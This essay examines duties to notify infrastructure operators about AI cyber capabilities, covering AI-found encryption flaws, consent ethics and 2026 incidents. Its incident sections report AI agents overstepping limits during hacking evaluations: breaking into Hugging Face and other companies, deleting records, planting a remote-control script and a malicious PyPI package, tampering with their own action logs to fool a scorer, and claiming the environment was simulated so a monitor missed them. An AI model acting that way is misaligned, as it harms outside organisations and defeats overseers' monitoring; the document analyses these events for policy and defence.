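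The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act includes cyberattacks among them. The European Commission supervises the developers and can restrict a model. Companies that build products on a model have an explicit right to complain about its developer, but a waterworks that attackers might target with the model has no right to comment before its release.

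Mussington wants the government to move from monitoring to active defence once leading models complete four of the seven steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems. In May they completed an average of 1.3, though that figure may well be out of date, since several stronger models have appeared. A fixed threshold could still make consultation more manageable. Utilities and vendors could agree in advance on what should happen when a model crosses it, for example a two-month delay while vendors patch the worst flaws, and wouldn't have to comment on every new model.

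### Weaknesses in encryption

Almost everyone who uses a computer relies on encryption, so a flaw in a common method affects banks, phone companies, waterworks and laptop owners. AI models began to find such flaws in 2026, and at first the results were published fairly openly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newly designed digital signature method, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

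In November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shown the results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government. Independent experts could therefore explain, when the news came out, that the attack was not practical.

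Anthropic and OpenAI handled another set of findings much more secretively because these concerned encryption in use today. Since the summer, the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. According to VandeHei, they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

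The findings became public on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The three agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the call (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

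The next day Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency's chief technology officer said it had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. So the US government knew for months and at least one ally knew before the announcement, but there is no sign that banks or utilities in general had any warning. Nobody has publicly named the affected methods.

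In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the companies had promptly notified the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

The usual disclosure process also doesn't fit this case. The maintainers of curl can fix a reported flaw by publishing one patch, but no patch can fix the mathematics of an encryption method, so everyone who uses the method has to switch to another. Because switching can take years, publishing the details would help attackers long before most operators could protect themselves, which is a strong reason to keep the details secret for now.

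The need for secrecy is a weaker reason to delay general advice. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and secrecy cannot protect data they have already taken. Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life. A utility that bought controllers in August without knowing about the findings might have to replace them early or run them with weak protection for 15 years.

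In the summer, the government could have urged utilities to buy only equipment whose encryption they could replace. A sudden warning might have hinted that someone had made a discovery, but officials could have presented the advice as part of the existing move to post-quantum methods. President Trump had signed an order in June setting deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin.

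Saying so little in December also caused harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of information quickly led to online speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Officials had to reassure people that their money was safe without telling them which methods were weak.

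The NCSC says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Both companies knew about the weaknesses months before a waterworks could have begun to plan, though a waterworks with old controllers needs that time more than they do.

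The NSA has the expertise to judge the findings, but it is an imperfect representative for utilities. Part of its job is to break other countries' encryption, so it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. The government could not have asked every operator, but it could have briefed a few people from the power, water, banking and telephone industries, since the Department of Homeland Security already sponsors security clearances for some infrastructure staff. They could have helped without the mathematics. A water industry representative, for example, could have told the NSA which controllers utilities were about to buy and whether the manufacturers could change the encryption before delivery.

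## Companies entered by AI models during tests in 2026

In several tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems whose owners had not agreed to be tested. The companies had less choice about when to reveal these break-ins than about when to reveal the weaknesses in encryption, because few outsiders knew about those weaknesses. Before releasing a model, a company usually tests how well it can hack, with many of the model's normal safeguards off so that the result shows its full ability. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computers.

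### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and its customers include many AI developers, among them OpenAI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and promised to contact affected customers directly as required.

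The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

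This notice came a week after the break-in ended, too late to prevent anything, but it was still useful to know who was behind the attack. A criminal might sell the stolen data or come back, whereas OpenAI could stop its agents and explain what they had taken.

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face customers' accounts without permission to create material on the site. OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face that week, more than six weeks before the July break-in, that its agents were misusing the service. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two events were connected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents going online against the rules in late May. The team may not have known about the Hugging Face accounts, and the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not understand what the agents had been doing.

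In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its agents had used four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. The agents had also got into a few accounts during other tests. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the "service owners", but the update does not mention telling the account holders.

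A break-in can harm a service's customer without harming the service itself. The technical report describes an agent that took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was unharmed. If OpenAI tells only the service about a break-in, the customer has to rely on the service to pass on the message. A waterworks whose control screen is on a phone company's network would be in a similar position.

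### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three organisations that its models had entered, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It sent them notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

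At one company, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In a longer account on 9 September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. At another company, an unreleased research model downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic mentioned neither the deleted records nor the script in its July account. It may have told the companies privately. They would have needed to know, because one might have had to restore its records from a backup and the other had to find and remove the script.

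In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the company's scanner was working as designed, since it routinely installs packages to check them for malware.

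Anthropic told the security company and the people who run PyPI. It is less clear whether anyone told the owners of the other 14 systems. The July account doesn't mention any such notice. In September Anthropic wrote that it had notified "all affected parties", which could mean these owners too or only the organisations its models entered. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that test new packages in isolation, so the other 14 probably suffered little, but their owners could check this themselves only if they knew what had happened.

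The research model had also scanned about 9,000 targets while looking for a way to finish its exercise. The July account doesn't mention any notice to their owners either. Individual notice would probably be excessive for most of them, since they received something like the probes that survey companies send every day. If it took ten minutes to trace and contact each owner, the job would take 1,500 hours. But Anthropic could easily publish the times of the scan and the addresses it came from, so that any owner could check their logs. A few owners have a stronger claim to a personal message because the model tried to get into their systems. Anthropic clarified in a correction on 10 September that the model had tried to get into several systems and succeeded at only one.

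### The January incident and the British tests

Anthropic's first search missed some runs. While collecting records in August for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system, changed account settings and read personal information about one person. The model had tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test prevented it.

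Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the company found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That is reassuring about major break-ins, but the number of smaller ones remains unclear. The owner of a system might also judge severity differently from the company whose model entered it.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The AI Incident Database attributes 17 events to the model, many of them attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. The institute detected and contained the activity, and nobody has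 identified any harm from it. The developers were in a similar position to the Linux maintainers in the Minnesota experiment, except that nobody had planned to deceive them.

Other testers have started to check their own records. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Days from event to notice

The table counts days from the start of each event. Anthropic has given only the month for some dates, so those entries are ranges.

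| Incident | Event | Developer identified it | Notice sent to owner | Developer's public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July (85–114 days) | 27 July (88–117 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August (182–242 days) | By 9 September (182–251 days) | 9 September (221–251 days) |

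Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the earliest of the first three break-ins by its models, and then three days to send a notice. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia at least 29 days after recording its agent's break-in there. A legal deadline for notice that started at discovery would have helped Services Australia but made little difference to the three organisations that Anthropic notified in July.

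Better monitoring would help more. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That might have been enough time to stop the agents, although an attack is easier to detect when you already know what it looks like.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another of its monitors, which reviews a model's work afterwards, would probably have missed the PyPI incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. An owner who relies on the developer for notice therefore also relies on the developer's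 monitor not accepting a model's false claims.

The companies' early accounts also contained mistakes. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and wrote that its models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. The risk of such mistakes isn't a good reason to delay notice, because an owner can start checking for damage without knowing why a model attacked, and the developer can send corrections later.

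### What the affected organisations received

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His staff had lacked such access when they tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on the company's own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, and contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack.

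Others in the industry were less satisfied. Several AI executives demanded that OpenAI explain how the break-in happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

Anthropic said in July that it was helping repair the damage at the two organisations it had reached. It hasn't named them, and to protect them it withheld most of the records of what its models did. That seems reasonable, but it means outsiders can't ask the organisations what they wanted or whether they got it. Neither OpenAI's first statement nor Anthropic's mentions compensation. Hugging Face could afford forensic specialists and had staff who knew how to use AI to investigate an AI attack. A small waterworks would probably need the developer to pay for that kind of help.

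Both companies invited outside reviewers. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without pay and received more than a thousand unredacted records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They looked mostly at 7–13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so they weren't asked to check whether OpenAI had found every outside party its agents affected, or how quickly it had told them.

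Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially ran for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Reviewers with that much access might find victims the company had missed. They could also ask the organisations Anthropic notified what it told them and whether that was enough to find the damage.

Most of the changes the companies have announced would protect outsiders by making another break-in less likely. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, and its monitors halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Federal guidance on test environments followed in October 2026. OpenAI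 also plans to specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to send one.

### Who has a legal right to know

Breach-notification laws mainly bind the organisation that was broken into. Every US state requires organisations to tell people when an intruder obtains certain kinds of personal information about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

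These laws don't require an intruder to tell the victim, presumably because legislators had criminals in mind. Unlike most intruders, an AI company that learns from its own records that its model broke in may be willing to admit it. The victim can't warn its customers until it knows about the breach. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so any deadline they faced would have started when Anthropic's message arrived. In the January case, the person whose information the model read probably couldn't have heard about it before August.

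California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines these incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law describes as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Breaking into a company and copying its data would not be enough. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents might come close, because some of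 them tampered with the records of their own actions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated aim was always to fool an automated scorer, not people. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a victim couldn't use it to get a copy.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those reports will also go to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model entered. A regulator could warn the organisation, but the organisation could not count on it.

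Ordinary negligence law comes closer. American courts often hold that someone who has created a continuing risk of physical harm, even innocently, must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. If an agent had left a remote-control script on a pump controller, reasonable care could well mean warning the waterworks. The rule fits a copied database less well, because the harm there is mostly financial or a loss of privacy.

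Legislators could require developers to notify a system's owner within 72 hours if their model enters it. The notice would have to list the times of the break-in, the machines involved, and anything the model read, changed or left behind. It should also state who has seen the copied data and when the developer will delete it. Anthropic had no legal duty to send notices, but it sent its first ones about three days after identifying the incidents, which suggests that the deadline is practical.

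### Advance notice and standing contacts

Anthropic could not have warned the owners of 9,000 systems about a scan that nobody expected. A general announcement that a company was testing models that week would have been almost useless, because the owners still wouldn't have known which systems to watch. If every AI developer sent such announcements, operators would soon stop reading them.

Some of the outside companies affected were predictable. Hugging Face hosts material related to the kind of test that OpenAI was running, and agents had already misused accounts there in May. Public software registries such as PyPI are also obvious places for a model to go. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had a web address with the same name as the fictional target, and the test's designers could have found this by looking up the name. They could have avoided the problem by using an address ending in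 ".example", which internet standards reserve so that no real company can own one. The test would have been slightly less realistic, because a model might recognise the ending, but that seems a minor drawback.

A developer could exchange phone numbers that someone answers day and night with the few services its agents are most likely to reach. A service could then call to ask whether suspicious activity came from the developer's tests. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, although it is unclear when its staff recognised it. If they had been able to call OpenAI before announcing the attack on 16 July, they might have identified the source several days earlier. OpenAI would have benefited too, because its agents kept attacking its own research systems until 19 July.

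Arranging contacts with everyone else is harder. Three days after sending its notices, Anthropic still hadn't reached one of the organisations its models had entered. A message can also go to the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. Websites can publish a security.txt file saying whom to contact about security problems, but a utility with no security staff is unlikely to have one. A sector body could pass on urgent messages instead. For water that might be WaterISAC, although most water systems don't belong to it.

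Stating which systems a model may touch would protect outsiders whom nobody had thought of. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did this. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the PyPI incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and never without a reminder.

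A written list of the systems a test may touch is therefore worth having, but the network should enforce it by blocking everything else. The developer could also use the list to identify any real systems that belong to outsiders, whose permission it would need before the test began.

The model also needs a way to end the task. In the incident with the 9,000 scanned targets, the research model searched for other systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic re-ran the exercise from that point with a command that let the model end the task without penalty if the test had broken. The model ended the task within four turns in every run.

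## Arguments for and against giving operators a say

The companies whose systems AI models entered during tests in 2026 clearly had grounds for complaint, but there are three views of what those grounds were: the systems belonged to them, the tests exposed them to a risk they hadn't chosen, or they had no part in a decision that affected them. A break-in that destroys records is wrong on all three views. The views differ on a break-in that does no damage, and on the release of a model, which doesn't involve entering anyone's computer.

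### Ownership

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes two main ways the law can protect what someone owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must get the owner to agree to a price. Under a liability rule, they can take or damage it without asking, but must pay what a court or other public body decides it was worth. An opt-in is a property rule. If a utility can't stop an agent from entering but can claim damages when the agent stops a pump, only a liability rule protects it.

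Property rules work badly when many owners have to agree. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract called Guidacres, whose 1,000 owners each value their plot at $8,000. A nearby town would pay up to $10 million to turn the whole tract into a park, so a sale at $9 million would leave everyone better off. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 to get a bigger share of the gains, the total price exceeds $10 million and the sale fails. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land at an official price. That price may be unfair to an owner who really values his plot at $12,000, since nobody can tell whether he is bluffing, and a court would have similar trouble putting a price on a day without water.

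The article also explains why a thief has to ask first, while a careless driver only has to pay. The driver can't negotiate with the people he might hit because he doesn't know who they will be, but the thief knows what he will take and from whom, so he could have made an offer.

An AI agent falls somewhere in between. Like the driver, the OpenAI staff who set an agent to work on medical spending didn't know what would happen, which in their case was that it would break into an Australian government portal. But the agent found the portal before it broke in, so it could have stopped there and someone at OpenAI could have asked for permission. Drivers rarely get that chance. The driver's excuse therefore seems to cover a first probe that happens to crash a fragile controller, but not a login.

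Calabresi and Melamed argue that a thief should be punished even if he offers to pay the full value of what he took. Otherwise anyone could turn a rule that requires the owner's consent (a property rule) into one that requires only compensation (a liability rule). An AI company helps by paying for the damage after a break-in, but if payment settled the matter, companies could treat break-ins as a normal cost of testing.

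Legal scholars still argue about when to require consent. *Optional Law in Property* describes many articles that defended liability rules, which let someone act without consent and pay compensation, even where bargaining is easy. It also describes replies from several property scholars that consent should remain the default for property. Requiring consent looks better for a waterworks, because asking one plant manager is easy and a payment months later doesn't help the customers who had no water.

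### A thousand signatures

Suppose a company wants to test 1,000 utilities, and each would agree with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, ten would refuse, and the chance that all would agree is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about four in 100,000. Even for a 50% chance of unanimity, each utility would have to agree with a probability of about 0.9993. A rule that requires everyone's consent therefore gives the most reluctant utility a veto.

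Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, makes the same point about traffic. If everyone in a town had to consent to the risk from everyone else's cars, any resident could stop all driving, and people would block each other in "a society of stalemates".

But the company can test the 990 utilities that agree and leave the other ten alone. Scans can likewise skip the addresses of operators who object. Requiring unanimity is a problem only when an activity can't leave out the people who object, as when a town wants one unbroken park. Releasing a model to the public has this problem, because the company can't guarantee that nobody will use it against ten particular utilities. So the fear of stalemate is a good argument against giving every operator a veto over a release, but not against asking operators before an agent logs in to their systems.

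The figure of four in 100,000 depends on the utilities deciding independently. If they all followed their trade body's advice, they might all agree or all refuse, and the chance that they all agree could be close to 99%. A respected trade body would make agreement much easier, but a bad decision by it would affect everyone.

### Imposed risk

When an agent stops a waterworks' pump, the risk to a hospital patient can explain why the patient has a complaint. Ownership can't explain it, because the patient doesn't own the pump. David McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the observation that we may impose some risks on people only if they consent, and others without asking. It is hard to say which risks require consent.

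Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks why people shouldn't be free to do anything to each other as long as they pay full compensation. Part of his answer is that people would fear some acts even if they knew they would be compensated. If your neighbour slips, breaks an arm and collects $2,000, you might think the money was worth the injury. But if someone tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid, and if he never does it, nobody pays you for the fear. People would be much less afraid of someone taking their car for a while and paying for the inconvenience.

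A harmless probe is more like the car, and an agent that can change the chlorine level in the water is more like the broken arm. If AI companies could enter any waterworks as long as they paid for any damage, people would worry about their water even in towns whose waterworks no agent ever entered.

Nozick also points out that paying for damage afterwards can leave all the gains with the side that did the damage. Suppose a company learns something worth $1 million from a test that does $10,000 of damage to a utility. If the company pays the utility $10,000, the utility is no better off than before the test. If the company had needed permission, the utility might also have got a new firewall in return.

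He has more difficulty with small risks. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to explain why a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury doesn't, and any cut-off looks arbitrary. He sees three options for a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the people harmed are compensated, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk is compensated. The puzzle is still open. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) addresses it by separating two ideas of risk, one based on how probable a harm is and the other on what is normal.

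Hansson assumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what could override that right. He rejects the usual answer, that the total benefits must exceed the total risks, because it lets one person bear a risk so that someone else can profit. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because that would rule out other people's driving, which is no use to her.

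Hansson's solution is for people to exchange risks. I accept the risk from your car because you accept the risk from mine. The risks can also differ, as when I live near a factory whose products I never buy and you live near one that makes things I use. But this would still allow a society in which one class did all the dangerous work and gained almost nothing from it. Hansson therefore requires the whole system to be equitable as well as to work to the advantage of each person exposed.

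Hansson's rule is a useful test for scanning. It doesn't require the utility's consent to being probed, but it does require that the utility benefit. The exchange looks fair if someone warns the utility that its control screen is open to the internet. If a company uses the utility's systems only to improve the company's own agent, the utility gets nothing in return for the risk.

### One controller in 10,000

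Suppose a probe halts one industrial controller in 10,000, and a company sends it to 10,000 of them. Each operator faces a risk of only 0.01%, which most would probably accept. But the chance that at least one controller stops is about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and the chance that three or more stop is about 8%. An operator who thinks only about its own plant has no reason to notice this combined risk, so the company has to calculate it.

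The risks also add up for each operator. If the 79 identifiable organisations that ran internet surveys in 2023 each sent this probe every week, a controller would receive about 4,100 probes a year and have roughly a one-in-three chance of halting at least once. Each organisation would add only about half a percentage point to that chance. Nozick thinks banning every act that contributes to a total like this would be too strict. But somebody has to decide which acts may continue, and he doesn't see how people could do that without a central authority.

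These figures are based on the assumption that controllers fail independently, and they may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves that each fail one time in 1,000. All three could fail together more often than once in a billion times, because a single fire could destroy them all. Controllers of the same model share the same flaws. In the extreme case, the probe has a one-in-10,000 chance of halting all 10,000 controllers and otherwise halts none. The average is still one halt per scan, but whole regions could lose their pumps at once and compete for the same technicians.

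The company could guard against this by first trying the probe on a few controllers of each model in its own workshop. These tests would probably reveal a flaw that affects every unit, but almost never one that affects one in 10,000 units at random, so the company would still need some way to pay for accidents.

If a halt costs $20,000, a one-in-10,000 risk of it is worth $2. Sending $2 to every operator would cost more in handling than the payments are worth. Nozick notes that people could pool such payments and use them to compensate whoever is actually harmed. If failures are independent, a company with $80,000 in reserve could pay for up to four halts, which would be enough in more than 99% of scans. But if all 10,000 controllers stopped, the company would owe $200 million, so it seems reasonable to ask for proof of insurance before a company scans equipment of this kind.

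Even a generous fund can help only operators who know what happened to them. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the number of leukaemia cases among 1,000 people from about ten to 15. Researchers can tell that the chemical is harmful, but not which patients it has harmed. Similarly, controllers stop for many reasons besides scans. If 20 of the 10,000 would have stopped that day anyway, one more would go unnoticed. Published scan times would at least let operators check whether a stoppage coincided with a scan.

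### Everyone affected

The idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them is old. In *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, Warren (2017) traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Most of the modern debate is about who should vote in a state, but in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Fung (2013) argues that the principle should also cover private companies whose actions regularly or deeply affect people's interests. AI developers would be an obvious case.

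The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision would, taken seriously, give everyone in the world a vote on everything. Whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part, so the only safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. AI agents raise a small version of the same problem, since their choices determine which operators they affect.

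Warren replies that people have a claim to a say only when a decision affects their ability to run and develop their own lives, and that the claim should grow with the size of the effect. This also answers Nozick's example, in which several people want to marry someone who loves another person. The choice affects all the suitors, but letting them vote on it would deny the person choosing control over their own life. Similarly, a waterworks has no claim to a say in an AI company's prices, but it does have one when the company's decision could cut off the town's water.

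Some philosophers prefer a narrower principle, that only people subject to a law or policy should have a say in it. A waterworks has no duty to obey an AI company, so on this view it would have no claim to a say in the release of a model. Warren objects that the narrower principle leaves out much of what now affects people's lives, because governments no longer control it.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* is more sceptical. It argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that the principle therefore can't settle who belongs in the group that decides, as its supporters want it to. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hold a vote, but it matters less for consultation, where including a few people who turn out to be unaffected does little harm.

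The paper also points out that if having a say depends on people's interests, it isn't obvious that everyone's say should be equal. In infrastructure, for example, a hospital with dialysis patients has far more at stake in the water supply than a household that can drink bottled water for a day. If 5,000 households and one hospital voted on when to test the pumps, the households would almost certainly outvote the hospital if it disagreed with them.

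### Where the views conflict

| Activity | Ownership | Imposed risk | Everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public code | No claim, because the licence allows it | Little claim until someone publishes a flaw | Maintainers should influence how reports reach them |
| Probing | At most, payment for damage | Acceptable if the risk is small and operators benefit | A say in the total amount of scanning |
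| Entering | The owner must consent | Depends on the danger | A say for the operator and for people whose data it holds |
| Acting | The owner must consent | Depends on the danger to the operator and its customers | A say for customers too |
| Releasing a model | No claim | Operators should gain enough to make up for the risk | Consultation, often through representatives |

The conflict is clearest when someone enters a system without damaging it. Japan's programme logged in to strangers' cameras to check for weak passwords, though owners are entitled to refuse such access. But the risk was low, and everyone gains when fewer cameras carry malware. Hansson's rule might well allow the logins for those reasons, and Japan's parliament took roughly that view.

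Acting without consent would be harder to defend for a waterworks, because the party that wants access usually supplies the risk estimate. Hansson observes that for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. A plant manager who is told that a login is safe 9,999 times in 10,000 can't check the figure, but may remember what happened the last time someone logged in to that controller. Requiring consent gives the manager a chance to mention it.

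The views also differ on whether the operator's consent is enough. A manager's agreement to a live test is enough if only ownership matters, but if risk or the interests of everyone affected matter, the manager can consent only on the utility's behalf.

For the release of a model, operators have to rely on the other two views. Neither supports a veto, but both support giving operators more than a press release. Hansson's view might support early warnings and help with repairs, and Fung's would support some influence over the decision.

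### Attackers don't ask

The most common objection to asking permission is that attackers never do, so a tester who asks only gives them more time. This is true, but burglars don't ask either, and nobody thinks this entitles a locksmith to enter a house uninvited to check the locks. A well-meant break-in makes a utility safer only if somebody tells the utility what to fix, so the objection is a good argument for notifying the utility.

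Asking operators first takes time. If attackers had a 1% chance each week of finding a utility's flaw, waiting two weeks for an answer would add about two percentage points to the risk. That could be worth accepting to learn that one of the controllers freezes during a scan. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw elsewhere, two weeks would be too long, and phoning the operator the same day would make more sense than sending a letter.

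The objection is more persuasive for model releases. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a long consultation about a new one mainly delays the defenders who would have used it. The objection is much weaker when the new model would let attackers do much more than they can now.

### Notice can leak

A warning about a weakness may reach someone who wants to exploit it. The risk depends on what the notice contains and who receives it. A company that learns of a break-in to its own database has good reason to keep the details private, but if a thousand utilities learn of an unpatched flaw they share, one careless employee at any of them could leak it.

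The sender can limit the danger by giving the full details only to the vendor. It could send the utilities an instruction, such as to take a certain model of controller off the internet until a patch is ready. Attackers could still guess from the instruction where to look, so it helps only if most utilities can follow it quickly. If they can't, it may be better to wait for the patch.

Advance notice of a test is usually safer, because the tester may not know of any flaw yet. The notice might help an attacker disguise an intrusion as part of the test, but giving the utility a phone number to call to verify the test would make that harder.

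### Refusing to hide poor security

Some operators would refuse a test because they know they would fail it, and the results would then make the sector look much safer than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 utilities have poor security, and half of these refuse, along with 5% of the other 800. The company would test 860 utilities, of which 100, or about 12%, have poor security, compared with 20% of all utilities.

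However, 100 of the 140 utilities that refused are also badly secured. A regulator that inspected only those 140 would find half of the weak utilities with about a seventh of the work of inspecting them all. Inspecting the utilities that refuse seems better than letting the AI company in anyway. A utility could still keep the AI company out, but it would have to accept the regulator's inspection. European banks have a similar arrangement, in which they can't refuse an attack test but do choose who carries it out.

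The drawback is that a utility might agree to a test just to avoid an inspection, which would make its consent less free. The regulator should accept good reasons for refusing, for example that the utility's own contractor tested the same systems last month, or that the controllers are too old to test safely.

### Silence

Small operators may never answer, and whoever wants to go ahead will be tempted to treat this as agreement. Nozick accepts that asking for consent is sometimes impractical, for example when a person has entered a monastery for six months under a vow of silence. A small waterworks is much easier to reach, although its staff may be busy with urgent repairs.

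If an operator doesn't reply, it is still reasonable to send a single standard probe, but silence should count as a refusal of a login or a command to a pump. The drawback is that small utilities that never reply would go untested.

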